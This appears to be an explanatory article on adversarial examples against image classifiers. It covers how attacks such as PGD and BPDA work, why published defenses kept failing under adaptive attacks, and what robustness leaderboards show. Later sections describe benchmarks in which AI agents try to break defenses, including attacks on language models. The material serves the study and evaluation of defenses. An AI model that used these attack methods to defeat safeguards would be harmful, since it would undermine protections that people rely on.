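# Broken defenses against adversarial examples as evidence that AI robustness is unsolved

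## What is an adversarial example, and when is a defense broken?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye altered a photograph of a cat that the image classifier Inception v3 labels correctly, changing no pixel by more than 2 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. People cannot tell the two pictures apart, but the classifier labels the altered one "guacamole" with a probability of about 99%.

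Researchers have been proposing defenses against adversarial examples for more than a decade, and a large share of those defenses failed once somebody designed an attack for them. People who work on AI safety cite this record as evidence that nobody yet knows how to make a learned system behave correctly on every input an opponent might choose. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher at Anthropic as of April 2026 (Risky Business, *Feature Interview*), is central to the record because he keeps re-testing other people's defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) got past seven of the nine defenses it examined, one of them only in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen it examined.

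### Where the discovery came from

The term "adversarial example" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On every network they studied, and for each image they tried, a simple search found a barely visible change that flipped the label. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich. These results contradicted the seemingly safe assumption that a good classifier ignores tiny changes, since such changes cannot turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else.

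Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On one small network that reads handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of the images. Adversarial examples lie close to the original images, but in directions that random sampling almost never hits, so a network can score well on ordinary tests even though it misclassifies some close variant of nearly every image. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network often fools another, even one trained on different images. The transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of their digit classifiers.

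Computer security researchers arrived at the same idea independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past machine-learning detectors. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. They call it a misconception that the field began with deep networks.

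### Distance and budget

Formally, an adversarial example for an image x with true label y is an image x′ close to x that the classifier labels as something other than y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one chosen by the attacker, such as "guacamole", which is harder.

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. These measures are proxies for whether a person would notice the change, and they suit images better than some other data. Biggio and colleagues point out that someone disguising a malicious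 PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and a spammer has to keep the message legible.

Much of the testing uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with a standard budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with red, green and blue values, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. These changes are hard to see, but they allow up to 17 choices for each number and as many as 10^3780 versions of a single photograph, far too many to check one by one.

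Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small changes are enough mainly because of the linear nature of neural networks. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. If every value moves by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by about 9.6. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by less than 0.2. A deep network is only roughly linear over such short distances, so this example doesn't prove the explanation, but it is consistent with the gap that Szegedy and colleagues saw between noise and deliberate attack.

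### How an attacker finds one

Attackers use gradient descent, the same method engineers use to train networks. Both work with the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

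The usual method for a fixed budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name has stuck, although the attack climbs the loss.) For ℓ∞ distance it runs like this:

1. Pick a random starting image within the budget around the original.
2. Run it through the model, compute the loss, and work backward through the network to get the gradient: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up.
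3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Go to step 2.

In symbols, with L for the loss and Proj for the pulling back, each round computes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)) )

Suppose the attack starts from the original image, for simplicity, and changes the same red value of 120 by 2 levels at each step. Four steps upward bring it to 128. A fifth would make it 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The attack also adjusts the other 3,071 numbers at each step, each in its own direction.

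The cat picture came from a targeted variant, in which each step raises the probability of guacamole. The losses Athalye printed correspond to a probability of about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20 and 97% at step 30. Attacks on defended models can take longer, and Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps. PGD looks for the highest loss within a limit on the size of the change, while a related attack by Carlini and David Wagner looks for the smallest change that works.

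This search for adversarial examples needs a usable gradient. If a defense makes the gradient unusable, an effect Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, the search fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a description of the attacker. This description is called the threat model, and Biggio and Roli build it from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For a typical CIFAR-10 defense, the attacker might aim to cause any wrong label, have white-box access, and be able to change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

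White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and how the defense works. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes in advance. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's answers, but can still train a substitute network and create adversarial examples for it that may also fool the original model. Researchers favor the white-box setting for evaluation because it gives the worst case, and a defense that survives it does not depend on keeping anything secret.

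Carlini's slide talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* defines a defense as a neural network that is accurate on the test data and resists adversarial examples. To measure the second property, an evaluator changes one term in a line of code, replacing the test images with A(test images, model), where A is an attack. The model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried.

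Robust accuracy measures performance only against attacks that someone has tried. Researchers would like to measure worst-case robustness, meaning correct behavior on every input the threat model allows. An attack is a search that can miss adversarial examples, so on a given set of images, robust accuracy can overstate worst-case robustness but never understate it. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker has to find only one successful attack but a defender has to show that none exists.

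Defenses therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defender has settled every detail of the defense and use knowledge of how it works. Athalye's altered picture of the cat stopped fooling the classifier when he rotated it by 22.5 degrees, so rotating every input by a random angle might defend against that particular picture. But an attacker who knows about the rotation can search for a change that works on average over many random angles. Athalye did so, and the classifier still labeled the new picture guacamole when he rotated it. The new attack required a perturbation budget four times as large, 8/255 instead of 2/255.

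An adaptive attack is tailored to a specific defense, so it is no longer adaptive when used against a different one. Tramèr and colleagues complain that researchers often test their own defense with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without considering what they would have to change.

### When a defense counts as broken

A defense is broken when an attack that stays within the defense's threat model lowers robust accuracy far below the figure the defense's authors claimed. Nobody has set a cutoff for "far below".

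Suppose a defended model correctly labels 95 of 100 test images when there is no attack. Its developers run PGD, find that the model still labels 80 correctly, and claim a robust accuracy of 80%. Someone else then designs an attack for this defense, with the same budget and access, and the model labels only 30 of those 80 correctly. The model is the same in both tests, so the other 50 images had adversarial examples within the budget all along, and PGD failed to find them. A better attack might also succeed on some of the remaining 30, so 30% is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on these images.

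A defense can be broken even if its accuracy under attack stays above zero. Tramèr and colleagues say that reaching 0% was not their goal, although they reduced most of the thirteen defenses they attacked to the accuracy of a baseline model, which means those defenses had added no robustness.

A test of a defense is fair only if the attacker stays within the threat model. With no limit on changes to the image, an attacker could replace the cat with a real photograph of guacamole, and every classifier would score 0%. Athalye and colleagues note that it is often easy to beat a defense by exceeding its limit with changes that are still invisible, but they avoided doing so because it would not have disproved what the defense's authors actually claimed. For the same reason, a defense can misclassify many images without being broken. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples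 made against it, misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images under their attacks, but they did not count it as broken because the result did not contradict its authors' claims.

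## Why did defenses that looked strong keep failing?

Most of the broken defenses looked strong because their designers had tested them with attacks that could not work on them. Someone who understood a defense could usually break it with a modest change to a standard attack.

Defensive distillation was an early case. Its designers trained one network in the usual way, then trained a second to reproduce the first network's probabilities rather than the original labels. They reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

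*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traces the defense's apparent robustness to the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns a raw score for each class into a probability. Distillation made the raw scores much larger. If the correct class leads every other class by 200 points, the other classes have probabilities of about 10^-87, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. A tiny change to the image then makes no difference to the loss, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the image. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores before the softmax and made two other minor changes, and a standard attack then worked on 96.4% of the handwritten digits.

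Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. One method gave a digit classifier an eleventh class, "adversarial", and trained it to put altered images there. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

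### The nine defenses of 2018

Athalye and colleagues looked for a common cause in nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks. They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. They broke six of the nine completely and a seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. All seven depended on obfuscated gradients.

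| Defense | How it works | Data and budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbors | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
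| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for a similar one from a generative network | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
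| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made on an earlier model | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Some researchers had also combined their defense with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the defense alone. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Ma and colleagues, who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense, though they had argued that it was hard to evade.

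### Three ways to lose the gradient

Gradients shatter when a defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Take a preprocessor g that rounds a pixel value x to the nearest tenth, and a classifier that computes the score

10(g(x) − 0.55)

and answers "cat" when the score is negative. At x = 0.52, g(x) is 0.5 and the score is −0.5, so the answer is "cat". Moving x slightly in either direction leaves g(x) at 0.5. The true gradient is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent stalls.

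The attacker can get around this by running the real rounding step forward but pretending that g(x) = x when computing the gradient backward. The gradient is then 10, so the attacker raises x. A step of 0.031 takes x to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The score becomes 0.5, and the label flips. If the attacker takes steps of 0.01 instead, the score doesn't change at 0.53 or 0.54, but the gradient computed this way is still 10, so the attacker keeps raising x.

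Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It works when the smooth stand-in behaves much like the step it replaces. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack useless against one defense and many times weaker against another.

Thermometer encoding, a real defense of this kind, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000 when it uses ten levels. Its designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behavior that makes small changes add up. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at the standard budget, or 80% when they added adversarial training, but the attack they had built for the encoded values was too weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps between zero and one with smooth ramps on the backward pass, and accuracy fell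 to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness, because the combined model had trained against the weak attack and was robust only to that attack.

Randomized defenses cause a different problem, which the paper calls stochastic gradients. If the model resizes each image at random, the gradient for one random size may be a poor guide to the next. The answer is to average over the randomness, as Athalye did with the rotated cat. For a random transformation t,

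∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

so the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. The designers of random resizing and padding had tried an attack that used a small fixed set of patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Averaging over fresh samples at each step reduced accuracy to 0%.

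Gradients can also vanish or explode, usually because a defense runs an optimization loop before it classifies the image. Computing the gradient back through that loop multiplies many factors together, as it would in an extremely deep network. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10^-30, and a hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10^17. Gradients that small or that large are of little use for guiding an attack.

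When a defense runs the image through an optimization loop g, the attacker can change variables. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is easy to differentiate and produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and never has to differentiate the loop. Defense-GAN's loop looks for the closest image that a generative network can produce, and the search found adversarial examples among that network's own images. A perfect version of the defense would have left them unchanged and had 0% accuracy, but the real loop is imprecise and altered them enough to defeat the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of the images, which is why they counted this break as partial. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, where it cut accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

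### Warning signs

An evaluator can often tell that gradients are obfuscated before finding a better attack, because the test results don't fit together. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Extra steps should help, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
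3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget, with perhaps 100,000 tries, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The list may miss some cases, but the thermometer paper's own results showed the second sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

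The same sign later helped to correct a faulty attack. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report that Carlini's 2018 re-implementation of stochastic activation pruning left out a step that averages the output over many random runs, so he had attacked a weaker model. Against the correct version, the original attack succeeded less than half the time even after 10,000 steps, while adversarial examples built on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random pruning on the forward pass but took gradients from the undefended network, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The defense was indeed broken, but the published evidence for that had been wrong for two years, and the mistake was found only because both teams had released their code.

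### Better tests, same result

After 2018, most researchers who proposed a defense also attacked it themselves. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They wanted to know whether the newer defenses were really more robust.

They chose thirteen from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. This was not a random sample, so thirteen breaks out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defenses fail. They did not pick the cases by outcome, though, and they reported on every defense they had selected. Ten of the thirteen papers already included an adaptive attack, according to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*

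The attackers got past all thirteen defenses with existing techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Twelve of the defense teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

One defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers meant it to ruin gradients, because a tiny change to the image changes which values are kept and makes the loss jump. They claimed 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step of their attack, which smoothed out the jumps.

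In another case the obfuscation was accidental. The defense combines many small classifiers and treats their answers as an error-correcting code, so that a few wrong answers should not change the final label. The code that merged the answers chained together logarithms and exponentials, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, switched to a better-behaved loss and restarted the attack several times, which cut accuracy from 57% to under 5%. The original paper had reported almost 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, half the full range of brightness, and had cited the graph showing this as evidence that its gradients were fine. Tramèr and colleagues call the same result a tell-tale sign of a broken gradient.

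Obfuscated gradients don't explain every failure. *The Odds are Odd* claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks with a detector that adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the raw class scores shift suspiciously. The detector can catch standard attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, because the resulting image is sensitive to noise, and those that continue until the classifier is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed an attack to match the raw scores of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged over the noise. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of it. The gradients had been usable before, but earlier attacks had used them to pursue the wrong goal.

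### Why the same mistakes recur

Carlini gives three reasons. First, evaluating a defense is hard, especially for people who come from machine learning and are not used to thinking like an attacker. Second, there are too few qualified reviewers. Each big conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who could not spot a bad evaluation. Third, authors have little incentive to try hard to break their own defenses. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which is difficult to publish. He adds that reviewers tended to reject papers with modest claims about a restricted attacker, which rewarded the sweeping claims most likely to be false.

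The 2020 results fit this account fairly well, though it comes from one participant and isn't a measurement. Most authors had tried an adaptive attack, so ignorance of such attacks can't be the whole explanation. Carlini was most worried that authors now knew about obfuscated gradients but still argued, at length and wrongly, that their defenses did not rely on them.

By 2024 Nicholas Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes errors that reviewers at a top computer-security conference could have caught without running any code. The defense, called Sabre, filters an image to remove adversarial noise before classifying it. The Sabre paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.5, meaning an attacker can change each pixel by up to half its full range. That is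 enough to turn every image into the same solid gray square, and no classifier can then get more than about 10% of ten equally common digits right.

The Sabre paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The Sabre team replied that their defense removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the image unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used. A paper at the previous year's conference had made a similar mistake, reporting that attacks mostly failed even when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

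Carlini found that Sabre's test code used a BPDA stand-in where none belonged. He removed it by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%. The authors said their released code was incomplete and sent a new version, which also rounded pixel values, a step missing from the published paper. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, the code rounds to the nearest tenth, as in the worked example above. It had no stand-in for the rounding, so Carlini added one, again by editing one line, and broke the new version. He broke a third version by deleting a line.

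That same year, Carlini gave a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, with a recorded demonstration against a defense from that year's conference. The model had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without an attack. Under its authors' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction made the model more accurate, following it in the opposite direction should make it less accurate. He changed one character to reverse the attack, and accuracy dropped to 5%. He did not name the defense, but it was probably Sabre, because the same conference had accepted Sabre that year, as he notes in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), and the Sabre paper also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one.

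Carlini's explanation had shifted somewhat by then. Hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could now break such defenses, so a shortage of experts no longer fully explained why bad defenses got through. He guessed that people still did not realize how hard the problem was, and so were not suspicious enough of claims to have solved it.

### Can a machine do the breaking?

If attacks could be automated, reviewers would not need to be experts, and authors would have no excuse for a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Tramèr also helped to build, tests whether AI agents based on language models can break defenses on their own. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the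 defenses written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code. The best single model cited, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

The benchmark, described in an earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), has 51 real implementations and 24 from a self-study course that re-creates published defenses in clean, simple code. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack. Most breaks by human researchers met a harder standard, and some of the implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, so a success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken.

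The best agent in that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It managed a useful single-step attack on 13 and a full iterative attack on 11. Some of the obstacles were mundane. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. But the agents also never worked out what to do when a gradient existed but did not lead to a successful attack, which is the same problem that had fooled the people who built the defenses.

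The 2025 results already show that "cannot be automated" is too strong a claim, though agents of that generation could not replace an expert. Newer models may well do better, but the benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing more recent than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there appear to be no published scores for models released in 2026. Automation has gone further in attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it proposes such attacks as the minimum test for any new defense.

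## Does the record show that robustness is unsolved?

The argument from broken defenses to an unsolved problem has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When someone has seriously attacked a published defense, it has usually failed.
2. The defenses that people attacked are a fair sample of the best methods available.
3. Therefore, nobody has a method that makes an image classifier robust.

The 2018 and 2020 studies leave little doubt that most of the attacked defenses failed. Whether those defenses were a fair sample is less certain. The lack of a known method for achieving robustness also doesn't establish the much stronger claim that no method can exist.

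### What a break can prove

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Athalye and colleagues also don't count a model as more robust just because attacks on it take longer. If an attack succeeds equally often on two models but takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other, they consider the models equally robust.

The same asymmetry makes the record look worse over time, whether or not the field is making progress. Surviving defenses can still be broken later, and broken ones stay on the list of failures, so the list can only get longer. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defenses, describes the cycle of defense, attack and new defense as a game of cat-and-mouse. A field making slow progress could produce that cycle just as easily as one making none.

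People draw conclusions of different strengths from the breaks. The weakest is that particular claims were false. A break proves this, because anyone can run the altered images through the model and count the errors. The breaks also suggest that the field's evaluations were unreliable, since authors and reviewers at leading conferences missed similar mistakes in 2018, 2020 and 2024. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical", because the tools for a proper test already existed.

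Broken defenses do not show that robustness is out of reach. If a dozen defenses fail because they hide their gradients, their failure is good evidence against hiding gradients but little evidence against methods that work differently. Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the techniques they defeated are worthless. They allow that some versions might improve robustness, though only testing with a strong adaptive attack could establish it.

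In 2020, just after spending two months breaking the thirteen defenses, Carlini wrote, "I believe in this research direction." He thought there was a good case that evaluations were improving, but said he didn't know whether the defenses themselves were.

Carlini gives a more exasperated assessment in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a slide talk from around 2022. He argues that the difficulty of defense can't fully explain the failures, because cryptographers face determined attackers too. By his count, they took about six years to arrive at AES, a widely used encryption standard that he calls "basically perfect". After more than six years, researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. Carlini's answer to whether this meant zero progress is "Obviously not", because researchers now know how to evaluate a defense correctly if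 they try hard.

The comparison with cryptography is less discouraging than it sounds, because a defender can earn confidence despite the asymmetry between attack and defense. Nobody has proved AES secure, but people trust it because expert attackers have failed to break it for more than two decades. However, cipher designers can choose any function that scrambles data well and lets the key holder unscramble it, while an image classifier has to match human judgments about which pictures show cats, and nobody can write that function down.

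### Did the attackers pick weak papers?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says people object that an attacker can always find an easy paper to break, and should therefore judge the field by its best research.

Neither of the two main studies was a collection of easy targets. The 2018 study took every eligible defense at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs by hand, but they took acceptance at a leading conference as a sign that independent reviewers had found the work interesting and sound. They reported on all thirteen defenses they chose, so they cannot have left out any that resisted their attacks, though they may have chosen ones that looked breakable.

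There is some reason to worry that the record is skewed, because so much of it comes from one person. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Carlini says that the papers he coauthored had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than everyone else's papers combined. His authorship doesn't make the breaks less valid, but his interests helped determine which defenses anyone tested.

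A better answer to the objection is to leave the broken defenses aside and look at how well the strongest ones do.

### The strongest defenses

The strongest defenses in the standard tests nearly all use adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over the training images:

min_θ E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training puts an attack inside that formula:

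min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

For each image x, the inner part searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent, usually with ten steps per image. Each round of training then takes about nine times as much computation.

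Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for the version of adversarial training that Madry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018. They saw no sign of obfuscated gradients. Their attacks worked on many images and failed on others, and Madry's team had already tested for all the warning signs. But they noted that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gave only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

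Since 2020, researchers have used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to compare defenses. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one searches at random without gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the 2018 method scores 44.04%, only three points below the original measurement, whereas many of the defenses presented alongside it fell to zero.

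These are the successive best scores on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Training data beyond the standard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Unlabeled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Additional photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Additional photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images |
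| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images |

The best score rose by about 22 points from 2018 to 2020, and by fewer than 8 over the next four years. All six models use adversarial training, and much of the gain came from more data and larger networks. Carlini says that the early trend had made him optimistic, since extending it would have put the best score at around 90% by 2024, but that progress then plateaued.

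The 2024 record appears to stand. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still ranks the same model first. A month later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed a different model as the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. That model adds a step called MeanSparse to the record holder, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. An adaptive attack that used BPDA, the stand-in gradient from the 2018 study, cut its score to 73.10%, slightly below the record holder's.

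AutoAttack can overstate robustness by much more than that. It measured 18.50% robust accuracy for k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020, but RobustBench's best known figure is 7.40%. The leaderboard lists both numbers for this reason, and the table above uses the best known one.

Some of the flattening may reflect a loss of interest. Bunzel counted 98 robust models in this CIFAR-10 category, none from after 2024. A plateau is weaker evidence of a barrier if few people submitted models during it than if many teams tried and failed to improve the results.

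How much protection 73.71% robust accuracy gives depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that 70% is much better than zero, but that an attacker can try four times and probably succeed once. If each try uses a different image and fails 70% of the time, the chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Even at 90% robust accuracy, 22 tries would give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who needs to alter one particular photograph may have no other image to try.

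Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The 98 models in Bunzel's comparison average 12.0 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The record model gets 93.68% of unaltered images right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so the record model makes about 13 times as many errors. Much of that gap comes from the type of network, since ordinary networks of a similar design reach only 95% or 96%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap to the best ordinary classifier widens to 29.5 points, and the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

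### Why the scores may stop near 90%

The most informative study of the plateau is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also built the record model. They wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. To find out, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images, it has the form

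L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains however large they get. The fitted value of E implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching people, who also score about 90% by the team's estimate, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record model took more than 10^21.

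Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their model got wrong after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team labeled the altered images and got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the originals. In some cases the attack had turned a picture into a fairly clear example of another class, so most of the labelers made the same mistake as the network.

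The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly matched its label. Leaving those out raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A flaw in the test therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the model's errors. The other 1,902 errors are real by this standard and make up about a fifth of the valid images.

The count of 727 is a rough estimate because it relies on only three human raters, all from the research team. The human score of about 90% also assumes that people would have correctly labeled every altered image that the model got right. Because the attack was aimed at the network, the score doesn't measure human robustness, and an attack designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

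Bartoldson and colleagues write that perfect robustness is impossible, but their evidence supports this only for the benchmark, where "horse" remains the correct answer even when the altered picture no longer looks like a horse. Their scaling formula is also limited because it extrapolates from one training method and one family of networks. It is good evidence that scaling up that method and those networks will not be enough. They recommend looking for better algorithms and network designs, and redefining the attack so that it produces only valid images.

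The best defenses are stronger evidence that robustness is unsolved than the broken ones are. After years of work on sorting small photographs into ten classes, the strongest known model still fails on about one valid image in five.

### Proof instead of testing

All the scores above are upper bounds on robustness. A certified defense includes a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's answer. The 2018 study did not test certified defenses, so its results are not evidence against them.

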